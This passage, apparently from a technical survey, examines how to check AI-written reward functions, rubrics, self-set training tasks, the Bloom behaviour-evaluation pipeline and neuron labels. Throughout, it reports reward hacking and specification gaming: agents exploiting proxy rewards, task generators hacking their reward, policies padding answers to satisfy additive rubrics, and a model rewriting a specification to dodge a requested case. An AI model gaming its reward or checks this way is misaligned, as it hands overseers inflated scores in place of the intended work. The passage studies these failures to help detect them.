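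Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) also had a language model write F, the measure of success, in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*. The model proposes a measure from a plain description of the robot and the task, then turns it into code. It does this three times, and a vote across the three measures determines which reward is best.

Cardenoso and Caarls ran the system ten times on each of five tasks. The best run beat the simulator's standard human-written reward on three tasks, but the average run was worse than the standard reward on all five, as was Eureka's. They identified the best run using measures they had written themselves, such as forward speed for a running robot. A user without such measures would need another way to tell which runs were good.

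Another substitute is to watch what the trained robot does. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the rewards and a video model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to describe what each trained robot did wrong. The system records every attempt so it can return to an earlier reward when a revision does worse. It finally picks the robot whose description best matches the request.

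On three unusual gaits, this produced an average accuracy of 51.2%. Accuracy fell to 10.7% without the record of past attempts, and to 1.9% without either the record or the video feedback. Sadikoglu and colleagues did not remove the video feedback alone, so the figures don't show how much it adds to the full system. (A rubric can also serve as a reward.)

### Choosing a measure that is easy to raise

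Reward hacking is one form of specification gaming, which means satisfying the wording of a specification without doing what its author wanted. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a boat in a racing game that circles to collect power-ups instead of following the track. In that case, the agent found a loophole in a reward that people had set. An AI system that writes the reward also chooses what to measure, so it can introduce a loophole before training starts.

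Suppose someone wants a four-legged robot to trot, which means moving diagonally opposite legs together. Sadikoglu and colleagues point out that a robot can score well on forward speed by pulling itself along with its front legs and dragging the hind ones. Forward speed is still a tempting measure because it is easy to compute and easy to raise.

A more sophisticated measure can also be easy to satisfy. Sadikoglu and colleagues scored the trotting gaits that several methods produced in simulated robots. Three video models rated the gaits, and a program computed a separate score from the simulator's data.

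| Method | Video models' rating (out of 5) | Score from simulator data |
|---|---|---|
| ROOT | 4.67 | 86.8% |
| Eureka | 4.67 | 79.6% |
| Language2Reward | 4.61 | 9.8% |
| LAPP | 3.94 | 0.0% |

Language2Reward almost ties with ROOT if the rating defines a good trot, but it fails badly if the simulator score does. That score multiplies survival, speed, leg coordination and smoothness, so a low score doesn't show which of them went wrong.

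None of these robots had trained to raise the video models' ratings, and training on such ratings can make the gap much wider. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent trained on a nut-assembly task with a vision-language model as its only source of reward. It collected high rewards without ever completing the task.

The simulator score is not conclusive either. On a sideways crab walk, ROOT scored 47.7% and a rival method 65.2%, yet people who compared videos slightly preferred ROOT to the rival methods taken together, with preference rates between 51% and 63% across three gaits. Using both kinds of score is still worthwhile, because a reviewer can use large disagreements between them to decide which robots to look at.

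### When one reward can safely stand in for another

Skalse and colleagues asked when raising a substitute reward, or proxy, could make the true result worse. Let π be a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the average total reward it earns under two reward functions. The pair is *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ with

```
J₁(π) < J₁(π′)   and   J₂(π) > J₂(π′)
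```

Switching from π to π′ then improves the result by the first reward and worsens it by the second.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms but lower on the true reward. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally, and the kitchen not at all, is not hackable if the robot cleans a fixed set of rooms, because no set scores higher than another on this proxy and lower on the true reward.

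That changes if the robot can act at random:

| Policy | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic half the time, and nothing else | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always clean the kitchen | 0 | 1 |

The first policy is better by the proxy and worse for the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies (those that may act at random), a proxy reward and the original are an unhackable pair only if one of them gives every policy the same score or both rank all policies in the same order.

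The argument is easiest to follow for policies that may toss a coin at the start and stick to the result. Suppose a pair of rewards is unhackable and neither reward is constant. Then some policy is best under both rewards and another is worst under both. Varying the probability λ of following the best policy rather than the worst can produce any score in between.

For any policy π, let α be the value of λ that matches its score under the first reward, and β the value that matches it under the second. If α and β differed, a mixture halfway between them would score higher than π under one reward and lower under the other, so the pair would be hackable. So α and β must be equal for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies identically. A longer proof covers policies that randomize at each step. The result also holds when considering only policies that are nearly the best.

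For a finite list of policies, however, useful unhackable pairs of reward functions usually exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original theorem, which failed for some very simple lists. For example, if a list has only two policies and one reward function gives them unequal values, a second can only keep their order, reverse it or make them equal.

Comparing an AI-written reward with F on trained agents tests only a finite set of agents. Eureka trained up to 400 per task (16 × 5 × 5), and even if the reward and F agreed perfectly on all of them, they might disagree on behavior that longer training could produce.

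The theorem is best read as a reason not to certify any proxy as safe for unlimited training, rather than as a prediction that a particular reward will fail. A policy that solved climate change and washed no dishes would make a dishwashing reward hackable, but a dishwashing robot won't happen to find that policy. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls it clearly too restrictive. That paper argues that a good definition should separate reasonable proxies from unrelated rewards and specify how low the true reward must fall before the result counts as hacking.

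### Bonuses that leave the best behaviour unchanged

Reward writers often add bonuses for progress, because a reward for the final goal alone gives too little feedback. One family of bonuses, potential-based shaping, provably leaves the best behaviour the same:

```
R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)
```

Here the action a takes the agent from state s to state s′, and γ is a discount below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The potential Φ can be any bounded function of the state. Over T steps, the discounted bonuses cancel in pairs, leaving

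```
γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)
```

The first term approaches zero as T grows, and the second depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

Suppose a robot is 3 metres from a door, Φ is minus the distance to the door, and γ is 0.9. If the robot steps a metre forward and then a metre back, its bonuses are 1.2 and −0.7, which total 1.2 + 0.9 × (−0.7) = 0.57 after discounting. If it stands still for two steps, it gets 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.57, so pacing earns no more than standing still. If the robot instead got a bonus for each step forward and no penalty for stepping back, it could keep earning reward by pacing forever.

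A reviewer who finds that an added term has this form doesn't need to test whether it changes the best behaviour. Other added terms do need testing. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) cites a proof that each of them completely changes the best policies for some reward and environment. The term in the Eureka example doesn't have this form, because it rewards the agent at every step for being in a good position, not only for getting closer to one. The guarantee for terms of this form weakens if training stops at a fixed time, since the agent can then influence the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T).

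### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Gleave and colleagues also developed EPIC, a distance between reward functions that requires no training run. It has two steps. The first removes any potential-based shaping:

```
C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]
```

The capital letters S, A and S′ stand for states and actions drawn at random. The second step finds the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of moves, and turns it into a distance:

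```
D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)
```

The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and scale, and 1 for exact opposites.

For example, suppose a robot should go to its charger and stay there. The intended reward function gives 1 for every step that ends at the charger. The shaped version adds a shaping term based on a potential of 2 at the charger and 0 outside, with γ = 0.5. A third version gives a reward only when the robot arrives from outside.

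| Move | Intended | Shaped | Arrivals only | Intended and shaped, adjusted | Arrivals only, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside to outside | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.375 |
| Outside to charger | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Charger to outside | 0 | −2 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.125 |
| Charger to charger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.125 |

The shaped reward differs from the intended one in three rows, but after adjustment the two are identical, so their distance is 0. The arrivals reward differs in only one row, but its correlation with the intended reward is about 0.45, which gives a distance of 0.53. A robot trained on it would repeatedly leave the charger so that it could return.

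EPIC can also find differences that a training run misses. Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards for a small grid that lead to the same best route when every move succeeds. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, because the best routes differ once the agent can slip.

A small distance limits how much an agent loses by training on the wrong reward, if the sampled moves cover what trained agents will do. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to show what happens when they don't. Mirage matches the true reward except near one hidden spot, which gives more reward than the goal. Its distance from the true reward was below 0.0001 when the moves were sampled from an expert, but 0.397 when they came from a mixture of expert and random moves. Agents trained on Mirage scored −30.4 by the true reward, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward.

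The first step can also cause problems because it evaluates rewards on moves that may be impossible. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that a reward learned from data can be inaccurate on such moves.

EPIC is hard to use on a new task mainly because it needs a trusted reward to compare with. Without one, a reviewer can compare several AI-written rewards with each other. A large distance between two of them shows that at least one needs attention. A small distance is weaker evidence that the rewards are correct if the same model wrote them all.

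### Tasks that a model sets for itself

Some systems generate the training tasks as well. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming puzzles that it had made up. The model writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The same model then has to work out the output from the program and input, a possible input from the program and output, or the program from several examples of inputs and outputs.

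Python executes each program to determine whether it runs and what it returns. It does this twice, to reject programs whose output varies. The model still chooses the programs and inputs. For puzzles about the program, the model also writes a message describing what the program does, and nothing checks that the message is accurate.

To steer these choices, Zhao and colleagues reward the task writer according to the share r of attempts that succeed:

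```
reward = 0        if r = 0 or r = 1
reward = 1 − r    otherwise
```

The reward formula gives zero to tasks that are always or never solved and the highest reward to those solved only occasionally. It does not distinguish a hard puzzle from one with a confusing description.

The method raised one 7-billion-parameter model's average score on human-written coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4, without using any human-written problems in training. But when Zhao and colleagues asked the model to write harder programs f that built on earlier programs g, it often wrote an f that just returned g(x). The new task was then no harder than the old one, so they dropped the idea. Some programs also contained variables that gave away the answer. Removing them made performance worse, possibly because the model got no chance to learn from the change.

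Later work found that variety shrinks as well. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025), Absolute Zero's questions became harder over time, but the model's outputs became less varied. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that training in such systems can collapse after early gains, and that tasks that look different may exercise the same skill. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites two groups. One attributes the plateau in long runs to task generators that hack their reward, and the other found that the filter on incoming tasks matters more for stability than the reward does.

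When no executor supplies the answers, some systems treat the model's most common answer as correct. If five of eight attempts agree on a wrong answer and three are right, training rewards the five, and the wrong answer becomes more common in the next round. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this feedback loop and finds that wrong majorities become much more frequent on harder questions.

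### When the executor repeats the model's misreading

An executor prevents that drift only for questions about what code does. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, trained a small model to misread "at most n" as "less than n". The model would usually answer one instead of two when asked how many of 4, 7 and 9 are at most 7.

In each round, the model wrote a one-sentence specification, a program and an input. Running the program on the input gave the official answer. The model then tried the task eight times without seeing the program. Training used the correct attempts from tasks it had solved one to seven times.

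| Program that supplied the official answer | Correct "at most" answers after three rounds |
|---|---|
| The model's own | 0–3% |
| One by the original model, without the misreading | 23–58% |

In the rounds that Chauhan and colleagues audited, all 1,302 of the model's own programs for these tasks contained the misreading, so running them confirmed the misreading. Tests that an agent writes for its own code have the same weakness. The executor did correct mistakes about Python itself. Before training, the model gave the wrong answer 61% of the time when Python rounded halves differently than the model expected. After three rounds of training, that rate was 4%.

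The second row is an upper limit on how much an independent answer can help, because the researchers knew that the original model did not share the misreading. Even a correct answer may have no effect if the model being trained never produces it. A second planted misreading, which counted "the k-th smallest" from zero, persisted for this reason. In one run, the independent program was right on 395 of 428 such tasks in the first round, but the model almost never gave the right answer, so training discarded nearly all of these tasks. After six rounds, the rate of misreading had fallen only from 100% to 96%.

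Fixing the first misreading introduced a new mistake. In the most successful run, after six rounds, the model answered 88% of tasks correctly when the limit was one of the numbers in the list. When it wasn't, the model increasingly counted the next number above the limit, and the share of answers that were too high rose from 7% to 46%. The limit was missing from the list in only 4 of the 10,924 training tasks, so almost none of them could have corrected this. Chauhan and colleagues could not isolate the cause. A test made only of cases the model used to get wrong would have missed the new mistake.

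They then asked the model for lists that left out the limit. It produced none in 2,061 tasks. Instead, it often changed the specification, for example by adding that "the cap value itself does not count". With that clause, "less than n" was the correct reading, and the independent program agreed with it. The original model, which had no planted misreading, wrote some of the requested lists but also added similar clauses.

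Chauhan and colleagues had taken agreement between the two programs as a sign that a list left out the limit. They discovered that this inference was wrong every time only when they looked at the lists after training.

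## Checking rubrics and concept labels that an AI wrote

Language models now write many of the rubrics for work that no program can judge, such as essays and medical advice. Developers use these rubrics to test and train other models.

### From a list of criteria to a score

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had two OpenAI models write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions. Each rubric has 7 to 20 criteria, which the models labelled as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. During training, a judge model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

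```
score = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)
```

Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. The weight wⱼ is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a pitfall. An answer earns points for avoiding a pitfall, whereas other rubrics give bad behaviour a negative weight.

Because the formula adds points, an answer can make up for a serious fault with trivial merits. Four optional criteria are together worth 1.2 points, which outweighs an essential criterion. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) warns that a model in training can learn to exploit this. One alternative is to give points for a group of criteria only if the answer meets all of them. Another is to show the judge the whole rubric and ask for a single rating. The single rating did best overall in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, but it makes a score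 harder to explain.

Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. Few projects can afford to involve so many experts, but benchmarks like HealthBench let researchers compare a model's rubric with an expert's for the same question.

### What two missing criteria do to a score

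Suppose someone with back pain asks whether to take ibuprofen. The table gives an invented expert rubric and a model-written one that leaves out two of the expert rubric's criteria.

| Criterion | Expert weight | Model's weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a safe dose | 30 | 30 | Yes | Yes |
| Asks about other medicines | 20 | – | No | Yes |
| Warns people with ulcers or kidney disease | 20 | – | No | Yes |
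| Lists symptoms that need urgent care | 20 | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Uses plain language | 10 | 10 | Yes | No |
| **Score by the expert rubric** | | | 60% | 90% |
| **Score by the model's rubric** | | | 100% | 83% |

Answer A fails two of the 20-point criteria, so it earns 60 of the expert's 100 points. The model's rubric omits those two criteria, so A earns all 60 of its points. The omission also reverses the ranking, so training on the model's rubric would favour answers like A, which leave out the safety questions.

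Every criterion in the model's rubric is sensible and the weights match the expert's, so a reviewer who read it line by line would find nothing to correct. A reviewer would notice the gap only by comparing the rubric with an independently written list, which is also how Sosso and colleagues found most of the faults in CLEVER's specifications.

A rubric can also include the right criterion but make it too weak. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) compared model-written rubrics for financial research with expert ones, and found that most methods included the experts' criteria but left out the values the experts had specified. For example, if a rubric only requires that an answer "states the company's revenue growth", without giving the correct figure of 12%, an answer with the wrong figure would pass.

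### How closely model-written rubrics match expert ones

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, measured how much a judge loses by writing its own rubric. They took 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. Experts then wrote a rubric for each question without seeing the answers. Judge models chose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric of their own, and with the experts' rubric. These are the results for four of the seven models, as the percentage of choices that matched the human ones:

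| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Experts' rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

Guessing would give 50%. The researchers deliberately picked hard pairs, such as those in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted, so these judges would do better on ordinary questions. The gap between the last two columns, which was between 22 and 28 points for all seven models, is better evidence because only the rubric changed.

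One of the questions was "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". It can't be answered without an interest rate, so the experts' rubric required pointing this out and asking for the rate. The model's rubric treated the question as answerable and checked the arithmetic. This led the judge to reject a request for the rate and accept a calculation based on an assumed rate of 3%.

Writing more rubrics didn't help GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy was 48.0% with 4 rubrics of its own and 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with only two of the experts' criteria per question, compared with 58.0% with a full rubric of its own. Across five methods, the model-written rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the experts' criteria, and between 54% and 76% of the criteria they contained matched nothing in the experts' rubrics. *RubricBench* calls these unmatched criteria hallucinations, which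 is too harsh, since experts can leave out sensible criteria.

Later in 2026, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, got somewhat better rubrics by testing them on real answers. Their system works as follows:

1. A model drafts five rubrics for a question.
2. A judge applies each draft to answers from a strong model and a weak one. The system keeps the draft that separates the two best.
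3. A model writes bad answers that the rubric might overlook, and an answer meant to satisfy every criterion. A reviewer model that hasn't seen the rubric looks for faults in them, and the system turns those faults into new criteria.
4. The system drops any criterion that the weak model meets clearly more often than the strong one, or that an evasive answer could satisfy.

Step 3 is the rubric version of looking for a bad program that meets a specification. Step 4 is riskier because it assumes that the stronger model is better in every respect. If the stronger model guesses more often when it doesn't know something, this step could remove a correct criterion about admitting uncertainty.

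Tkachenko and colleagues then ranked eight new answers to each question, once by their rubric and once by the experts' rubric. The average correlation between the two rankings over four benchmarks was 0.428, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The best earlier method averaged 0.393. On HealthBench alone, their correlation was 0.388. They recommend that experts always review the results.

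Rubrics can't be expected to agree perfectly with experts, because experts also disagree with each other. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts comparing two research reports agreed on the better one 71.4% of the time. Rubrics from a model trained on their choices matched the experts' choice 65.68% of the time. For that task, little of the remaining error can be attributed to the rubrics. However, that model learned from thousands of expert judgements, which a model writing rubrics from the question alone doesn't have.

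### A good alarm but a poor target

A rubric can be used to detect that answers have got worse or to improve them, and correlations like these don't distinguish between the two uses. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, tested each use separately on 105 HealthBench questions. Three models wrote rubrics from the questions alone. GPT-5.6 Terra answered each question, then edited its answer as little as possible so that it passed every criterion in a model-written rubric. In a separate version, it edited the answer to fail every criterion. A judge scored the answers by the physicians' rubric before and after the edits.

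The answers edited to fail lost between 55% and 70% of the physicians' criteria they had previously met. The answers edited to pass improved little. With rubrics by Claude Opus 5, they gained 11% of the physicians' criteria they had previously missed, and with the other two models' rubrics, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

The worked example shows how this can happen. Answer A already passes the model's rubric, so revising it to meet that rubric won't add the question about other medicines. But if A lost its dose and its list of urgent symptoms, it would score lower on both rubrics. Experts and models tend to agree on the obvious criteria, and a strong model's answers already meet most of those. Skalnes and colleagues found some support for this, in that the criteria an answer already met resembled the physicians' criteria more closely than the criteria it missed did.

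Training on model-written rubrics can still raise expert scores. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model on HealthBench questions and scored it on others by the physicians' criteria:

| Source of the reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall rating, without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Model-written rubrics | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubrics based on reference answers | 35.9% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |

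The model-written rubrics based on reference answers did about as well as the physicians'. This doesn't contradict the editing experiment. The trained model had 7 billion parameters and probably missed many obvious criteria at the start, so it could improve a lot before the rubrics' omissions mattered. The best rubrics also used information that was not in the question.

### Training hard against a rubric

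In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models for longer on automatically generated rubrics and distinguished two ways the score can mislead. The judge can give credit that the rubric doesn't allow, or the rubric can reward the wrong things.

To measure the judge's errors, the researchers took criteria on which an answer had just begun to earn credit and asked three stronger models whether it deserved that credit. When GPT-4o-mini judged medical questions, all three models rejected 39% of the new credit early in training and 65% by the end. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, read claims into answers that never made them, and gave credit for being on the right topic.

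*Rubrics as Rewards* also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, both for training and for the main evaluation. Some of the reported improvement may therefore be due to lenient grading. However, the trained models also improved on a multiple-choice science test, where the judge had little influence.

A stricter judge didn't solve the other problem. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the three stronger models compared answers from before and after training. Given the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions. Without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. They also rated the answers on scales from 1 to 7:

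| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while only 8.6% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. A model can earn most of the points by adding material, and the trained answers did become longer and contain more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that this evidence is correlational, since they didn't train on rubrics with a different balance. Judge models, not people, compared the answers, but such models are known to favour long answers, so that bias can't explain why they preferred the shorter ones here.

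Expert rubrics have a milder version of the same fault. In HealthBench, 76.1% of the rubric weight rewards answers for including something. The trained model's HealthBench score was still rising when training stopped, and judges' verdicts on HealthBench questions differed in the same way depending on whether they saw the rubric. A good score on an expert rubric therefore doesn't rule out this problem. Ruling it out requires someone to compare whole answers without using the rubric.

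Several groups have tried to make rubrics harder to exploit:

- Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, add criteria during training by comparing the current model's answers with those of a reference model. This improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics.
- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step, so that the model never trains on quite the same rubric twice.
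- *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects and repairs them before training starts.

Unlike leaving out criteria at random, adding criteria during training can supply ones missing from the rubric, provided that whoever compares the answers notices their flaws.

All of this assumes that the judge's verdicts depend on the criteria. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test that reverses the meaning of a criterion and grades the same answer again. The verdict should change every time. On a sample from HealthBench, it changed in only 16.8% of the cases involving the model Gemma and 32.2% of those involving LLaMA. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may not have been true opposites, but that is unlikely to account for so many unchanged verdicts. Like a vacuity check, the test finds criteria that have no effect on the result, and anyone can run it on a new rubric in a few minutes.

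### Criteria that change while people grade

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found a difficulty with the obvious safeguard of having an expert approve a rubric before anyone uses it. They gave nine professionals who worked with language models a tool in which GPT-4 suggested criteria. The professionals could edit the suggestions, and they graded a sample of outputs as good or bad. For most of them, the task was to check names that a model had extracted from 100 tweets.

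Eight of the nine were pleased with the suggested criteria. But several changed their minds about the criteria once they started grading, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Some wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of mistakes they hadn't expected, and others reinterpreted existing ones. Two people had a rule that the extracted names must be proper nouns, and at first they failed any output that broke it. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that *most* of the names be proper nouns.

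Participants could interpret a criterion differently even when it stayed the same. Some wanted no hashtags in the output, but one of them wanted the model to ignore `#Nike` altogether, while another wanted it to write "Nike" without the symbol. Both got the same code, which searched for the symbol and suited only the second person. A third participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

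An expert who approves a rubric in advance therefore hasn't seen the verdicts it will produce. They may approve it sincerely and still reject those verdicts a day later. The study shows that this can happen even to people who like the rubric. But the study was small and most participants worked on a task that wasn't their own, so we can't tell from it how often this happens to, for example, a physician with 20 years of experience.

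Drift isn't always an improvement. Changing "all" to "most" may correct a rule that was too strict, or it may lower the standard to what the model can manage. De Millo and colleagues had the same worry in 1979 about programmers who repaired a specification after seeing what the program did. One participant had the opposite problem and gave an output a bad grade only to be consistent with earlier grades.

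Later work tries to get the experts' reactions to real outputs before fixing the rubric:

| Work | How experts' reactions enter the rubric |
|---|---|
| *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) | A model learns criteria from the comments that experts write in the margins |
| *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) | A model revises an existing rubric, and adds criteria only where the experts' critiques reveal a gap |
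| *APTER* (2026) | Experts trace each disagreement with the judge to a bad answer, a judge's error, a flawed rubric or a flaw in the general criteria behind it |

In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, a judge model scored the revised rubrics against reference criteria. The revised rubrics covered more of those criteria in five of six fields and no less in the sixth, but they also included a few more inappropriate criteria. *APTER* keeps its general criteria fixed during each training run, which makes the scores within a run comparable. Revisions to the criteria take effect only in the next run.

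Attune, the system in *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026), goes further and doesn't require criteria at the start. It compares records with each other, scores them and then works out criteria that would explain the scores. The user can edit these criteria, change a record's score, or build up a set of records with known scores to measure progress. In one example, a clinician is ranking simulated casualties, and GPT-4.1 has given the most urgent score to both a child with no pulse and a child making eye contact. In a study with eight experts, participants came to trust the system's criteria quickly. That trust is convenient but calls for caution, because criteria that a model derived from its own scores can make a mistaken score look well founded.

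Grades are also unsteady. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The reliability of the overall rating was 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone repeated their rating exactly. A single person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points on a 0-to-10 scale to clearly exceed the noise.

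Between the two rounds, the researchers tuned an AI system to the first set of ratings and used it to choose new ideas. The new ideas seemed better, but the improvement disappeared once the analysis allowed for how each person's rating of the repeated idea had changed. Despite the paper's title, the evidence is stronger for inconsistency than for a shared drift, since the 0.44-point rise in the repeated idea's average rating could be chance.

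The weight people gave to originality, feasibility and other qualities stayed stable. This suggests that experts are more reliable at deciding how much each criterion matters than at giving a single grade. But everyone in this study used the same eight criteria, so nobody could add one, as Shankar's participants wanted to.

### Evaluations in which a model interprets the behaviour

In the cases so far, a person could at least read the rubric. Some tools for testing AI behaviour give a model a much freer hand. Anthropic's Bloom, which Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe, starts with a researcher's short description of a behaviour, such as sycophancy towards a user with delusions. It then has four stages:

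1. **Understanding.** A model writes a detailed account of the behaviour, including how it arises and why it matters.
2. **Ideation.** A model invents situations that might bring the behaviour out.
3. **Rollout.** A model acts out each situation with the AI system under test, playing the user and any software tools.
4. **Judgment.** A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The headline result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

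The later stages reuse the text from the first stage. If that text leaves out a form of the behaviour, the situations are unlikely to provoke it and the judge is unlikely to check for it, so the system under test gets a reassuringly low score. The worked example has the same problem, but there two criteria are left out rather than a whole type of behaviour. The text is short, and comparing it with the original description takes less effort than any other available check.

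Gupta and colleagues compared scores from 11 judge models with their own on 40 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with them best, with rank correlations of 0.86 and 0.75. The researchers acknowledge that this is probably partly because they had adjusted the judge's instructions after seeing these two models' mistakes. The 40 transcripts cover 12 behaviours, an average of only three or four transcripts each, so agreement could be poor on one behaviour even though the overall correlation is high.

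People scored transcripts that Bloom had already produced. This tests the last stage but can't reveal situations that the second stage failed to generate.

To test the whole process, the researchers also instructed models to display ten odd behaviours and checked whether Bloom could tell these models from ordinary ones. It could for nine of the behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, but the transcripts showed that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much, so Bloom was probably right. However, deliberately planted behaviours are easier to find than subtle ones, and the result depended on which model played the user. With GPT-5 in that role, the two models' scores for excessive pep differed by about 1 point, compared with about 6 with other models. A low score from a single configuration is therefore weak evidence that a behaviour is absent.

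### Labels for the features inside a model

Researchers who study the inside of language models face a similar problem with the labels they use. A network contains many units, called neurons or features, that become active on some pieces of text. To make sense of these units, researchers have models write labels for them, such as "names of European capitals". Each label is a definition of what the unit responds to.

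In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced an automatic way to write and score such labels. GPT-4 reads passages that activate a neuron and proposes a label. Then, much as in back-translation, GPT-4 receives only the label and predicts how active the neuron will be on each word of other passages. The score measures how well the predictions correlate with the real activity.

A bad label can still get a high score. Suppose a neuron is active on 10 words out of 1,000, and its label covers 20 words, including those 10. The label is wrong about half the words it covers, but its correlation with the neuron's activity is about 0.70, because the label correctly excludes the other 980 words. If a neuron responds only to Paris and London, the label "European capitals" could also score well on text that seldom mentions any others.

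Jing Huang and colleagues tested the labels more strictly later that year. They checked whether a neuron was active on *all and only* the text that its label described, much as one would test a definition on things it should include and things it should exclude. They also changed the neuron's activity to see whether this affected how the model handled the concept. Even the highest-scoring labels had high error rates, and changing the neurons' activity had little or none of the expected effect.

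These failures are separate because a label can describe exactly when a neuron is active even if the model doesn't use the neuron for that concept. A monitoring system that relied on a neuron labelled "deception" would need the label to match when the neuron is active. A developer who switched the neuron off to reduce deception would also need the switch-off to have that effect. Both tests apply to newer methods, but the error rates don't carry over because the experiments covered single neurons in GPT-2 XL, an old model.

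### New words that a model learns and then defines

Researchers can also start with a behaviour and give it a name. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) adds a new word to a model's vocabulary and trains only the numbers that represent the word, using examples of a concept. Prompts that use the new word to ask for that kind of answer then produce the behaviour.

The researchers then use questionnaires to ask the model what the word means, for example by requesting a plan for an answer of that kind, and have Gemini summarize the replies. They had trained one word to make the model produce incorrect answers, and the model's replies described exactly that. The description can't have come from the word's starting point, because they had started its training from the numbers for "single", which has nothing to do with mistakes.

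A description could sound right to a judge and still be wrong, so the researchers test its effect on the model by replacing the new word in the prompt with the description. If the behaviour appears again, the description has captured at least something that the model acts on.

The model offered some synonyms that people would consider unrelated but that had a similar effect on its answers, and these passed the test. A definition can therefore pass and still mislead a human reader. Anyone who wants to understand the concept needs a second test, in which a person reads the definition and predicts what the model will do.

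The test can also miss a definition that covers too much. Suppose the word for incorrect answers were described as "answers by a careless student". That description might produce as many wrong answers as the word itself, along with spelling mistakes and missing steps that the word never caused. The description would still pass a test that counts only wrong answers. To catch the difference, the researchers would have to compare the two sets of answers on qualities the word was not supposed to change.

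## Deciding who writes, tests and approves the definitions

If one AI system writes the definitions, the solution and the tests, a single misreading can get into all three. Researchers have proposed several ways to divide the work, and most of them can be combined.

### People check the question and the kernel checks the answer

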